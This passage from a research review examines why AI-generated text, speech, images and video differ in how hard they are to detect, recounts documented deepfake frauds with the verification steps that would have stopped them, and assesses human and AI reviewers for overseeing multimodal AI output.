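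Hasan, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection*, tried to show that some videos are inherently harder to detect. They used Fréchet distances, which compare statistical summaries of two collections, and found that clips from AniFaceDiff, a diffusion model, were closer to real footage than clips from HyperReenact, a GAN. They concluded that even an ideal detector would make more mistakes on AniFaceDiff. But an ideal detector's error rate depends on the total variation distance (TV), and the Fréchet distances only set an upper limit on TV. The generator with the lower limit can still have the higher TV. The paper's human results also count against its conclusion, because viewers' averaged ratings separated AniFaceDiff clips from real ones with an AUROC of 99%, which means TV must be close to 0.9 or higher.

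### More text, more seconds, more frames

A detector can succeed despite a small TV if it sees enough items from the same source, as Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) argue in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. In the example with the 60% and 40% feature, a verdict on one sentence is right 60% of the time. A majority vote over 25 independent sentences would be right about 85% of the time, and over 101 sentences about 98%. In general, the number of items needed grows in proportion to

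(1/TV²) × log(1 / (1 − A)),

where A is the AUROC the user wants. Halving TV therefore quadruples the number of items.

This result assumes that one source produced all the items, that they are independent, and that the detector knows both distributions. A social media account with hundreds of posts comes fairly close to meeting these assumptions, but a single essay by an unknown student doesn't. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) treats the single essay as a separate problem. Chakraborty and colleagues also cover dependent sentences, where the number needed rises with the number of sentences per topic and with how strongly each depends on the ones before it. Schnell notes that extra text needn't reduce even an ideal detector's error to zero.

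In an experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues, giving a simple classifier two passages instead of one raised its AUROC from 73% to 97%. Combining two independent, normally distributed scores would raise it to only about 81%, so much of the gain probably came from something else, perhaps the many extra training examples that pairing creates.

Longer recordings are also easier to check, but each added second helps less than independent evidence would. In *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (Shi, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the equal error rate of the speech detector AASIST fell from 5.9% for half a second of speech to 1.0% for two seconds. If each half-second had provided independent evidence and the scores were normally distributed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.1%. Errors within a clip are probably related, as with repeated checks of one phone call.

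In practice, audio detectors may not use the extra sound in longer clips. *RawTFNet* (2025) reports an error above 10% for clips shorter than two seconds, about 5% for clips of two to four seconds (the length used in training), and slightly more for clips of four to eight seconds.

Video is even more repetitive, since neighbouring frames are nearly identical. *MOZAIC* (Raza, Hafez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether multimodal models could tell if the picture, the voice, both or neither was fake in short clips of people talking. Increasing the number of frames from 8 to 64 changed the accuracy of three models by less than two points and made the other two worse. In a second task, identifying how each video was made, the models scored 5 to 8 points higher on six-second clips than on three-second ones, but the longer clips included none from the generator that the models almost never identified.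 Without that generator, the average gain was 0.1 points. The models scored close to chance on both tasks, so the experiment can't show how much a good detector would gain from more frames.

Hasan and colleagues tested ten trained detectors on five-second clips and on full-length videos. The average AUROC was 66% for the short clips and 68% for the full videos. With full videos, it rose by 30 points for AniFaceDiff and fell by 16 for FaceFusion, a face-swapping program. The two tests seem to have used different numbers of videos, so length may not be the only cause of these differences. Still, the results give little reason to expect full videos to be much easier to check than short clips.

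### Changes on the way to the checker

Copying text from a chatbot into an email doesn't change the words or the word probabilities that detectors can use, although a person or another model may still edit the text. Audio, images and video are usually compressed, which removes fine detail that many detectors rely on. For example, Ebrahimi and colleagues explain that some audio detectors look for irregularities in individual samples.

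Compression lowers the scores of existing detectors for images, speech and video, but it may not destroy the evidence that something was generated. *Harder or Different?* (2024) examines this for speech by dividing a detector's loss of performance on new recordings into two parts. The part that remains after training on the new kind of recording reflects how much harder the recordings are, while the part that training removes reflects how different they are. For recordings with new compression and encoding, most of the loss came from difference. These recordings were also harder for only the smallest of the four detectors.

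Shi and colleagues' results also support this. They trained on speech with 30 kinds of degradation, and AASIST's error on two-second clips was 0.9% for clean recordings and 1.5% for those with the worst compression and packet loss. On half-second clips, its error was higher for clean speech (8.2%) than for the most degraded speech (6.9%). For images, the best teams in the NTIRE challenge also trained on distorted pictures and did almost as well on altered images as on unaltered ones. Suitable training therefore seems able to prevent much of the damage compression does to detection, at least for speech and images.

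Recompression can also remove clues that were never evidence of AI generation. A video file stores some frames in full and others as changes from their neighbours. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, found that counting the frames of each type separated real from generated clips in one benchmark with an AUROC of 99.9%. The clips' sources had evidently encoded them differently. When the researchers re-encoded all clips with the same settings, the AUROC of a detector called ReStraV fell from 85% to 60%, barely above the 59% its features scored when distinguishing two collections of real videos.

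Speech collections contain similar clues, such as silence. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (2026), trimming the silence from the training and test recordings raised the equal error rate of a classifier built on one layer of a pretrained speech model from 3.2% to 16.0%. A detector that relies on silence could fail when someone trims the silence from a clip. Some of the apparent damage that social media processing does to detection may come from the loss of such accidental clues.

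### Unfamiliar fakes and unfamiliar genuine items

Generator shift has a general explanation in learning theory. Hasan and colleagues use a standard bound:

error on new fakes ≤ error on old fakes + ½ × discrepancy + λ

The discrepancy measures how differently detectors of a given type can treat the old and new fakes, and λ is the lowest combined error that one such detector can achieve on both. A detector can therefore do badly on new fakes because they differ from the old ones, even if the new ones are no more realistic. The formula gives only an upper limit, so it allows such failures but doesn't predict them.

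Pagon and colleagues' results support this explanation for video, faces and speech. In all three, detection was better predicted by a margin (distance from genuine items minus distance from known fakes) than by distance from genuine items alone. For speech, the correlation between distance from genuine items and detection never exceeded 0.36, compared with 0.70 for the margin. *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) likewise found no clear relationship between a video generator's overall quality and how hard its output was to detect.

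Raza and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. They trained PE-AV, a model that processes sound and picture, to identify which parts of a clip were fake. When they left FaceFusion out of the training data, the model's F1 score on FaceFusion clips fell from 99% to 77%. Leaving out either of the two generators that redraw the whole frame lowered F1 by less than one point. Both belong to the Wan 2.2 family, so training on one probably helped the detector recognise the other.

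Detectors also make errors on genuine items that are unfamiliar to them. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment by Weixin Liang and colleagues in which seven text detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary, they flagged only 12%, even though the essays now contained AI-written words. The detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, but it is also common among people writing in a second language. Researchers who built detectors specifically for essays from a graduate admissions test found no such disadvantage for non-native speakers. In video, Cakiroglu and colleagues could tell some collections of real clips apart using only the motion data in the files, with an AUROC of up to 98%. A detector that learns what one collection looks like may flag real videos from elsewhere.

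These failures could make one medium harder to check than another if it has more generators, if its generators are replaced faster, or if its training examples cost more. For each medium, the table gives the number of generators in one large benchmark and a rough cost for new fakes, based on the prices in earlier sections.

| Medium | Generators in the benchmark | Cost of 10,000 fakes |
|---|---|---|
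| Text | 11 (RAID) | about $200 for 500-word texts |
| Image | 42 (NTIRE 2026) | a few hundred to a few thousand dollars |
| Audio | 140 (MLAAD) | – |
| Video | 31 (AIGVDBench) | $1,000–20,000 for five-second clips |

The counts show how many generators the researchers collected, which may have little to do with how many people use each one. They also don't show how fast generators replace one another. If a few companies produce most AI text, a text detector can handle most of it by learning a few styles, which is plausible but untested.

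Video is the most expensive medium to generate, and some of the output is unusable. Raza and colleagues discarded 13% of the clips from FaceFusion and 45% of those from one of the Wan generators, so it took about 180 attempts to get 100 usable clips from that Wan generator. That could raise the upper estimate in the table to about $36,000. A university group might not be able to afford this for every new generator, but a company that sells detectors probably could. The price of fakes alone therefore seems unlikely to explain why commercial products do worse on video.

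### What generators learn to imitate

Developers train chatbots to follow instructions and give answers that people like, which tends to produce a recognisable style. Xu and colleagues compared models before and after this training by having them continue human-written sentences. The detector GPTZero gave continuations by the original Llama-3-8B an average 96.7% probability of being human, compared with 30.3% for the instruction-trained version. Pangram, another detector, gave 98.8% and 17.1%. The gap was similar for Qwen3-8B.

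The comparison is strong evidence that instruction training makes text easier for current detectors to recognise. It may also explain why text from better chatbots hasn't become harder to detect, although Sadasivan and colleagues expected it to. But it doesn't prove that models without instruction training write more like people. Developers train detectors mainly on chatbot text, so detectors may miss text from these other models because their training data included little of it.

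Image, voice and video generators learn mainly from recordings. A diffusion model, for example, learns to predict the noise that developers have added to real pictures. It is not rewarded for a helpful tone or a tidy structure, as chatbots are, so its output might stay closer to genuine material than theirs does. This is conjecture. Testing it would require comparing the same image or voice generator before and after tuning to users' preferences. Some image generators, perhaps including Adobe Firefly, may also have a recognisable style.

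### Traces that people notice and traces that software measures

Fakes that people spot easily can be hard for software to detect. Of the seven groups of fakes that Hasan and colleagues tested, AniFaceDiff's were the easiest for people, who scored 99%, and the hardest for the ten detectors, whose average AUROC was 49%. The human score is based on the average of about 17 people's ratings per clip, so a single viewer would do worse. The detectors date from 2018 to 2023, and newer ones might find traces that these missed.

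Higher resolution also helped people more than it helped the detectors. People's AUROC rose from 88% on low-resolution clips to 96% on high-resolution ones, while the detectors gained only about one point on average. A viewer has to see a badly drawn tooth clearly to notice it, but several of the detectors may have relied on patterns that were present in both versions or absent from both.

This difference could explain why people and software rank the media differently. Most readers can't tell a chatbot's essay from a person's, but software can add up small differences in word choice over hundreds of words. In video, a strange movement may be obvious to a viewer even if a detector wasn't trained to detect it. The experiments on individual generators support this explanation within video, but extending it to all four media is speculative.

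Training can change which medium is harder to check. Raza and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, without special training, correctly identified 44% of clips in which only the picture was fake but 8% of those in which only the voice was. After training on examples from the benchmark, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni, could tell real from fake voices with 87% accuracy and real from fake pictures with 65%. All the fake voices came from one voice converter, while the fake pictures came from three generators, so the fake voices may have been easier to learn to recognize.

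## Do documented frauds exploit the media that are hardest to check?

Documented frauds exploit the hardest-to-check media only to a limited extent. In the best-documented cases, the criminals opened with an ordinary message and added a cloned voice or a fake video when the victim needed to hear or see someone familiar. Detectors do worst on video, but none of the frauds below relied on video alone. Calling a number the victim already had would probably have exposed most of them, however good the fake was.

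### The Hong Kong video conference

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup became suspicious of a message about a confidential transaction. The employee then joined a video conference in which the chief financial officer appeared to confirm the request, according to Il Post's *La truffa da 36 milioni alla banca Fideuram* (2026). The firm lost about $25 million. Il Post calls the victim a financial institution, but Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the target and that the criminals had used fake voices and images.

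According to Hong Kong police, the other participants in the conference were fake too, and the criminals had prepared the footage in advance. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. Doing so before the first transfer would have prevented the loss.

The video convinced the Arup employee after the message had failed to. In experiments, people usually recognise fakes more easily in video with sound than in text, but those participants knew that some items were fake. The employee's doubts were about the request, and seeing familiar colleagues apparently settled them.

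### Fideuram

The fraud against Fideuram, the private bank of the Italian group Intesa Sanpaolo, took about €95 million in three days in February 2026. *Stealing 100 million with a Whatsapp* (Williams, 2026) gives the fullest account of the sequence, summarising a Milan court's seizure decree. The table combines this summary with Il Post's account, which is based on reporting in the newspaper Corriere della Sera.

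| Medium | Recipient | Apparent sender | Possible check |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp message | Fideuram's chairman | Chief executive of Intesa | Call the number the chairman already had |
| Phone call, allegedly with a cloned voice | Chairman | A lawyer he knew | Call back through the law firm's switchboard |
| Documents, sent at least partly by email | Chairman | The same lawyer | Ask Intesa whether it had issued them |
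| WhatsApp message | Head of finance | Chief executive of Fideuram | Call the chief executive |

The chairman noticed that the first message came from an unfamiliar number, but its tone and references convinced him. The supposed chief executive wanted to buy a foreign bank in secret and claimed technical problems prevented Intesa from paying directly. The documents included a confidentiality agreement, a power of attorney apparently signed by Intesa's top managers, and eleven payment instructions on the law firm's letterhead.

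The last message in the table told the head of finance to expect a request from the chairman for urgent, confidential transfers. The request that followed came from the real chairman, so even a perfect voice detector would not have flagged it.

The first €4.98 million went to a Portuguese company's account at Banco BPI on 23 February, the day of the first message. Six transfers to other Portuguese companies followed on 24 February, and four transfers worth €42.6 million went to an account in Hong Kong on 25 February. That day, Banco BPI warned Fideuram that the payments looked suspicious, and internal checks then uncovered the fraud. Fideuram recovered the money from Hong Kong, and the authorities froze another €13.1 million that was still in Portugal. About €39.5 million was missing, or €36 million according to several newspapers.

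The evidence that the criminals used AI is weaker than the evidence for the transfers. *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (Reuters, 2026) relies on two unnamed sources for the claim that the criminals cloned the lawyer's voice, and both banks declined to comment. *Voce falsa dell'AD di Intesa con l'IA* (Il Fatto Quotidiano, 2026) instead reports that they cloned the voice of Intesa's chief executive. Both versions could be true, but a human mimic could also have made the call.

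Milan prosecutors are investigating at least two similar cases, according to il Giornale's *Con Whatsapp e l'IA truffate tre banche* (2026). In one, a bank manager allegedly authorised transfers of about €24 million in May 2026 after hearing a cloned voice. The other cost a smaller bank about €2 million. Both banks reported the fraud themselves, and investigators have recovered some of the money. Reuters describes a 2025 case in which criminals used an AI imitation of an Italian minister's voice to obtain nearly €1 million from the businessman Massimo Moratti, who later got it back.

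### The US indictment of November 2026

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York announced charges against three men accused of taking about $129 million from companies around the world. The US Department of Justice's announcement, *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026), calls the technology "super intelligence". Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026) points out that the announcement doesn't name the tools. Police arrested the men in Spain and the United Kingdom between June and September, and the extradition requests are pending. No court has yet tested the allegations.

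An Associated Press report, published by ABC News as *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026), describes the alleged steps:

1. An employee, often in the accounting department, received an email that seemed to come from the chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction.
2. In a phone or video call, the defendants used AI to imitate the chief executive's voice and sometimes the face.
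3. The supposed chief executive referred the employee to a lawyer at a major law firm, whom the group also impersonated.
4. The lawyer told the employee to wire large sums to foreign accounts, and the group converted the money into cryptocurrency.

An employee could have called the chief executive's office before the second step, or looked up the law firm's number before the fourth. The report doesn't explain how the victims discovered the fraud.

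AI was probably more useful for imitating the chief executive than the lawyer, because an employee may know how the chief executive sounds but not how a lawyer they have never met sounds. Prosecutors allege that the group used AI to imitate lawyers too, but they also allege that one defendant used a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call" to sound convincing. In the Fideuram case, however, the chairman knew the lawyer, so an unfamiliar voice might have ended the fraud.

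The group allegedly targeted thousands of companies, including hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company. If, for illustration, it approached 2,000 and succeeded with 1%, it would have had 20 victims, and an average loss of about $6.5 million would account for the whole $129 million. A fraud can therefore be very profitable even if nearly everyone sees through it or ignores it.

### Frauds that used only text or a photograph

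Frauds that use only text can cause losses just as large. Between 2013 and 2015, the Lithuanian Evaldas Rimasauskas obtained more than $120 million from Google and Facebook by posing as one of their hardware suppliers. He registered a company in Latvia under the supplier's name, and his group sent emails that appeared to come from the supplier's staff and asked for payment to new accounts. Forged invoices, contracts and letters helped convince the banks that the payments were legitimate. He pleaded guilty in 2019, and a New York court sentenced him to five years in prison.

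No chatbot of the time could have written those emails convincingly, so the fraud did not depend on AI text being hard to detect. A call to the supplier on its usual number would probably have uncovered it.

Williams describes another fraud from before voice cloning became easy. The fraudsters posed as executives and persuaded employees to pay for supposedly secret transactions such as takeovers. They took more than $1 million, and a US court sentenced one participant to 43 months in prison in 2018. The story was almost the same as the one told to Fideuram's chairman eight years later.

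Photographs tend to serve a different kind of fraud, in which the criminal needs to pass as someone else for months. In July 2024, the US security company KnowBe4 disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker who used a stolen American identity. The application included a stock photograph altered with AI. The applicant passed a background check and four video interviews, in which the applicant's face matched the photograph. KnowBe4 discovered the deception when security software detected malware loading on the new employee's computer.

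An image detector might not have helped much. Jiang and colleagues found that detectors do poorly on photographs that are only partly altered, and honest applicants also retouch their portraits with AI. Comparing the picture with stock photographs or meeting the applicant in person could have raised suspicion.

SecurityWeek reports on a US indictment over a similar scheme, in which North Korean IT workers allegedly earned at least $88 million over six years through "deepfake identities" and other methods. That term could refer to photographs, video or both, so the total can't be counted as a loss from fake images.

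### Two fakes that failed

In July 2024, Bloomberg reported that an executive at the carmaker Ferrari had received WhatsApp messages about a secret acquisition. They appeared to come from chief executive Benedetto Vigna, but the number was unfamiliar. A caller then imitated Vigna's voice convincingly. The executive noticed that the intonation was slightly mechanical and asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, at which point the caller hung up.

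The criminals used nearly the same method as at Fideuram: WhatsApp, an unknown number, a secret acquisition and a familiar voice. The executive may have become suspicious because of how the voice sounded, but the question confirmed the fraud, because a voice clone doesn't give its operator the real speaker's knowledge.

In the other case, the trouble began when the company asked for a different medium. According to *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud*, a post on the blog Frank on Fraud, managers at Telekom Malaysia had an impostor attend an exit interview by phone in place of an employee who had left years before. When the interviewer asked for video, the managers allegedly used a program to put the former employee's face over the impostor's. The blog says a $20 million fraud began to unravel at that point. US prosecutors have charged three employees, but the blog is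 a weak source for the details.

Asking for video can therefore help even if the viewer can't recognise a deepfake, because the criminal needs more equipment, preparation and footage to fake it. This protection weakens as face swaps become cheaper. Criminals may also offer video themselves, as they did at Arup.

### Authority, secrecy and live conversation

Most of these frauds begin with text. People may have most trouble recognising AI in text or images, which could explain this choice, but email and WhatsApp are also the usual ways to reach an employee, and criminals used email in the same way before chatbots, as in the Google and Facebook fraud. If criminals simply chose the medium with the weakest detectors, they would mostly use video.

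Detecting AI-generated text, even perfectly, also doesn't show who sent a message, which is what the recipient needs to know. A chief executive may use a chatbot to write a genuine email, and a criminal may write a false one by hand. Detecting a synthetic voice on a phone call is stronger evidence of fraud, since a colleague rarely has an innocent reason to use one.

Authority partly explains the victims' behaviour, since the messages appeared to come from chief executives, a finance chief and a minister, and lawyers made the requests look official. Fraudsters can also use authority without imitating a particular person, and a victim who has never met the supposed official has no real voice to compare with the fake one. US Department of Justice prosecutors in Brooklyn allege that five people posed as immigration judges, officers and lawyers to deceive people who were looking for an attorney.

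Callers who pose as customer support also have no need to sound like anyone the victim knows. Kunzelman (2026), in *'Oh, my God! Bro, bro, I'm going to spaz out!'*, reports that thieves posing as support staff for Google and a cryptocurrency exchange tricked one stranger out of bitcoin worth more than $240 million. The IRS, in *Guilty plea and superseding indictment announced in social engineering scheme* (2025), puts the total taken by the wider conspiracy at $263 million, about twice the sum in the November 2026 indictment.

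An urgent, secret request leaves the victim with less time to check and a reason not to. Fideuram's chairman believed a leak could ruin the acquisition, so asking a colleague would have seemed like a breach of trust. The fraudsters also told Arup's employee and the companies in the US indictment that the transaction was confidential. Secrecy therefore explains better than the choice of medium why the victims didn't use checks that were easily available.

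A live conversation lets a criminal answer objections, but a fraud can succeed without one. The Hong Kong footage was prepared in advance, and Rimasauskas needed only written messages. Conversation is also risky for the criminal, because the victim can ask something unexpected, as the Ferrari executive did.

None of these explanations accounts for success on its own. The attempted fraud at Ferrari used authority, secrecy and a live cloned voice, and it failed. A proper test would compare how often the same story succeeds with and without a clone, but the public record doesn't allow this because it consists mostly of successes.

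The cases support a narrower claim about undetectability, that a familiar voice or face can overcome doubts that a message leaves. Barrington and colleagues found that people are bad at telling a cloned voice from the real speaker's. This helps criminals most when the victim knows the person being imitated and treats recognition as proof. It doesn't explain why companies release millions on such proof.

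### Call-backs and second approvers

A call-back checks the communication channel, so the employee doesn't have to judge whether a voice, face or message is real. The employee ends the conversation, finds the person's number in the company's own records and calls it. This works equally well after an email, a cloned voice or a fake video, because the criminal doesn't control that number. It fails if the employee takes the number from the suspicious message, or if the criminal has taken over the real person's phone.

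In the scheme described in the US indictment, the supposed chief executive refers the employee to a lawyer. This resembles a call-back, but the criminals chose whom the employee would contact. The employee may feel that they have checked the transaction because two people confirmed it, but both belong to the same group, so the second confirmation adds almost no evidence that the transaction is genuine.

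Second approvers can fail for the same reason. Suppose that each of two approvers misses 30% of frauds. If their mistakes are independent, both miss

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

If the second approver trusts the first, the two together still miss 30%. Fideuram's head of finance was in a worse position, because the criminals had also sent him a message to prepare him. An independent approver would have had to contact Intesa or Fideuram's chief executive without relying on the chairman or on incoming messages.

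The size of a payment is an imperfect warning sign. According to Il Post, nearly €100 million was normal for an operation of this kind and well within the means of Fideuram, which manages €450 billion. The new payees were more unusual. Holding later payments to an unknown company until the first had cleared further checks could have limited the loss to €4.98 million instead of €95 million. This might not have worked if only the later payments made Banco BPI suspicious.

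Fideuram and the authorities recovered or froze about €55.7 million, 58% of the total, because Banco BPI's warning came within two days. Banks can also check a transfer for an unusual payee, amount or route without hearing the call that led to it. These checks produce false alarms too, but they don't become less accurate when voice generators improve.

### Official losses and company surveys

Loss statistics are little help in comparing the media. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $16.6 billion in losses from internet crime in 2024, including about $6.6 billion from investment fraud and about $2.8 billion from business email compromise. Business email compromise covers frauds in which criminals impersonate executives or suppliers to redirect payments, whether they use only email or also a cloned voice.

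British figures have the same limitation. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported losses of about £451 million in 2024 from frauds in which customers made the payment themselves. It groups these frauds by the story the criminal told, such as a romance, an investment or an order from a chief executive. A rise in one of these categories could come from better voice clones, more attempts or more reporting by victims.

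The FBI received 21,442 complaints of business email compromise that year, so the average loss was about $129,000. The alleged total in the US indictment is a thousand times that average, though it covers several victims. Cases that make international news are therefore a poor guide to ordinary fraud, where a criminal may not bother to prepare a video conference.

Pollsters ask companies about deepfakes directly, but their samples are often unrepresentative. In a May 2024 poll by the consulting firm Deloitte, about 26% of executives reported that deepfakes had targeted their organisation's financial or accounting data in the past year. The more than 1,100 respondents were attending an online seminar about generative AI and trust. People whose companies had been attacked this way were probably more likely to attend, and nobody checked whether the reported incidents involved deepfakes. The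 26% also includes failed attempts, so it doesn't measure how many companies lost money.

### Which frauds become known

Large losses are more likely to lead to a police investigation, a court document or a news story. A company that loses €20,000 may prefer to keep quiet, and one that loses nothing has even less reason to report the attempt. Accounts of failed attempts, such as the one at Ferrari, are therefore especially valuable, but the companies that disclose them may be those with the most striking stories.

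Claims that a criminal used AI often depend on the victim's memory. An employee who has transferred millions may be less embarrassed to have believed a perfect clone than an ordinary impostor, and may sincerely remember the voice as more convincing than it was. Companies, security vendors and prosecutors can also benefit from emphasising new technology. The accounts may still be true, but a press report of "AI voice cloning" is weaker evidence than a recording or software found on a suspect's computer.

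Emails and WhatsApp messages usually leave a copy, while a phone call leaves none unless someone records it. Even with a recording, a detector may be unable to determine whether the voice was AI-generated, because compressed speech causes many errors. Investigators can therefore establish the text steps of a fraud more firmly than the voice step, which newspapers usually put in the headline.

Frauds also differ in how soon they are discovered. A missing payment shows up in the accounts, so the Fideuram fraud lasted three days. A false identity can go unnoticed for as long as the impostor does the work, and the alleged North Korean scheme ran for six years. Known cases may therefore understate the use of fake photographs and documents compared with cloned voices, even if the images are no harder to detect.

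## What do the differences imply for overseeing AI systems that produce several media?

A company that runs an AI system already knows that the system's output is AI-generated, so many of the detection results matter less to it. It needs to know whether the output is false, is harmful or imitates a real person. A stranger who receives the same picture or recording first has to find out where it came from.

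Suppose an AI agent phones a customer in a synthetic voice and offers a refund. The company can read the agent's instructions, compare the voice with the one it has licensed and check whether its rules allow the refund, while the customer can judge only by the call. The table shows how some earlier findings apply to the company and the customer.

| Finding | Company checking its own system | Stranger |
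|---|---|---|
| Detectors fail on new generators | Matters little, because the company knows the origin | Often the main obstacle |
| Compression hides traces | The company has the original file | Often has only a compressed copy |
| People mistake most voice clones for the real speaker | Reviewers can't rely on their ears to spot an imitation | A familiar voice proves little |
| Rare targets produce many false alarms | Applies to harmful output | Applies to fakes |

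Content labeled as AI-generated can still cause harm, so a label can't replace a check of the content. Shen and colleagues found that people were generally less willing to believe or share posts they thought were AI-generated, but there were exceptions. The researchers compared two sets of 50 posts that participants considered about 90% likely to be AI-generated. On a scale from 0 to 1, willingness to share averaged 0.65 in one set and 0.05 in the other. The posts people were more willing to share had better-matched text and pictures and a stronger emotional effect. The researchers chose the posts for this contrast, so the comparison doesn't show how common such exceptions are.

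### Human reviewers

People who can't recognise AI output may still be good at judging what it contains. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simple tasks, had four people answer each of 315 questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They were right 84% of the time on pictures and 76% on arithmetic and symbols. If three reviewers were each 84% accurate and made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right 93% of the time.

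Such checks are slow. Pavão's participants took about seven seconds to decide whether a picture was real, but questions about a picture's content typically took a minute to answer. At a minute each, 10,000 pictures would take about 170 hours. At ordinary speeds, 10,000 texts of 500 words would take about 350 hours to read, or about 550 hours to listen to if a voice system read them aloud.

A company could save time by sending a second reviewer only the cases the first is unsure about, but this works only if reviewers know when they might be wrong. In the experiment by Ivory and colleagues, confidence was almost unrelated to accuracy for voices. Rechecking the least confident half of those answers would have found only about half of the mistakes, no better than rechecking a random half. It would have worked slightly better for faces. But the participants were judging whether voices and faces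 were AI-generated, and people may have a better sense of their own mistakes when they judge whether a voice sounds threatening. A company would have to measure how well its reviewers' confidence matches their accuracy for each medium.

People who review speech may also need to hear more than a short clip. In *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?*, Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) asked people which of two replies suited a speaker's tone. Median accuracy was 63% for single utterances and 90% for whole conversations in which the speaker became frustrated. The study had only 12 participants, including two of the researchers, and the two tasks differed in more than length. Still, a company that cuts calls into short clips could be discarding evidence its reviewers need.

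Even moderation that combines people and software misses some harmful material and wrongly flags some safe material. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) examines posts from Bluesky, a social network that uses both. Two of the researchers judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts unsafe. They also judged that about 16% of the posts Bluesky had moderated were safe.

### AI models as reviewers of images

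AI models can review far more material than people, but they are less reliable with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues arranged 544 questions in 136 groups of four near-identical ones and put each question to 18 models six times. They used the answers to estimate how often a model would get all four questions in a group right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers. For the nine best models, the estimated rate was 83% to 97% on text-only groups and 64% to 89% on groups with pictures. The table shows three of these models.

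| Groups answered correctly 16 times out of 16 (%) | Arithmetic and symbols | Reasoning and language | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98 | 89 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98 | 84 | 70 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83 | 83 | 62 |

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%). The 73% partly reflects the choice of questions, since 58% included a picture and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. Claude Fable 5.2 classified the errors, and a classification by Gemini 4 Carbon put the share at 72%.

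Letting a model reason for longer helps much less with pictures. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on arithmetic and symbols but only from 67% to 70% on vision. A model that has misread a picture may reason from the wrong facts, and it may give no sign of doubt. OpenAI's models hedged in 7% of the cases they got wrong, Google's in 14% and Anthropic's in 39%. The researchers didn't count hedges in correct answers, so it is unclear whether hedging is a useful warning.

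These small error rates matter because a generator can make many attempts. If a reviewing model misses 4% of harmful pictures and its mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of 16 harmful pictures gets through is

1 − 0.96¹⁶ = 48%.

Mistakes on similar pictures are probably related, which would lower this figure but could let a whole series of similar pictures through.

*HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in multimodal models on 2,876 visual questions that people find easy. Judging quality is even harder, partly because people disagree about it. In *Think Before You Score* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% on a benchmark for choosing the better of two generated images, where guessing would score 50%, though newer models may do better.

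In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested moderation tools on AI-generated pictures and found that the tools were usually right when they flagged a picture as harmful but missed many harmful ones. They were particularly poor at recognising stereotypes and hate speech, which depend more on meaning than nudity does.

Models can be better at judging a picture's origin than its content. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, including fakes from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. GPT-5.6 Sol reached a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, against 88.5% for people in their twenties. In an earlier study with the same portraits, 1,667 adults of all ages were right 85% of the time, so people are sometimes far better than chance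 with images.

However, the models were less balanced than people in how readily they called a portrait fake. Claude Fable 5 caught every AI portrait, but its average balanced accuracy of 91.9% implies that it also flagged about 16% of the real photographs. If 100 out of 10,000 portraits were AI-generated, it would flag all 100, along with about 1,600 real photographs. A company that already knows which portraits its system made doesn't have this problem.

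### AI models as reviewers of speech

The simplest way to review speech is to transcribe it and check the text, but transcription discards much of the evidence. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) tested voice systems on calls in which the words stayed the same while the sound changed. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity cut off while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The transcription program Whisper missed 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds.

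Systems that process the sound directly also tend to follow the words. When the sound called for a protective action, 28 such systems carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for a pipeline that read only the transcript. The four leading systems recognised the sound cues about as often as human volunteers did. All four identified the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none applied the required hold.

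Written rules seem to help. On emotional calls, the leading systems clearly outperformed the transcript pipeline when their instructions stated the rule, but did no better when the rule was implicit. Mangla tested agents that handle calls, not models that review them, but reviewing models probably also need explicit instructions for cases such as a frightened whisper or a second voice coaching the speaker.

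Miller and colleagues tested how well models judge speech, using the same tasks they gave people. On whole conversations, the best model chose the suitable reply 54.5% of the time, close to guessing, while people scored 88% to 94%. On single utterances, Gemini 3 Pro scored 65% with a hint to listen for emotion, about the same as the median person. When it received two contrasting recordings of the same words and had to match each to a reply, its score rose to 91%.

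A reviewing model might therefore do better if it could compare a recording with a neutral reading of the same words. *SpeechParaling-Bench* (2026) also reports that model judgments closely matched human preferences when the models compared pairs of spoken responses. The newest models Miller and colleagues tested were from the Gemini 3 generation, so current models may need less help.

### AI models as reviewers of video

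In the broadest test of safety classifiers, they performed far worse on video than on any other medium. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general models and specialised classifiers, which on average caught 86% of harmful requests in text, 89% in images and 90% in audio, but only 42% in video.

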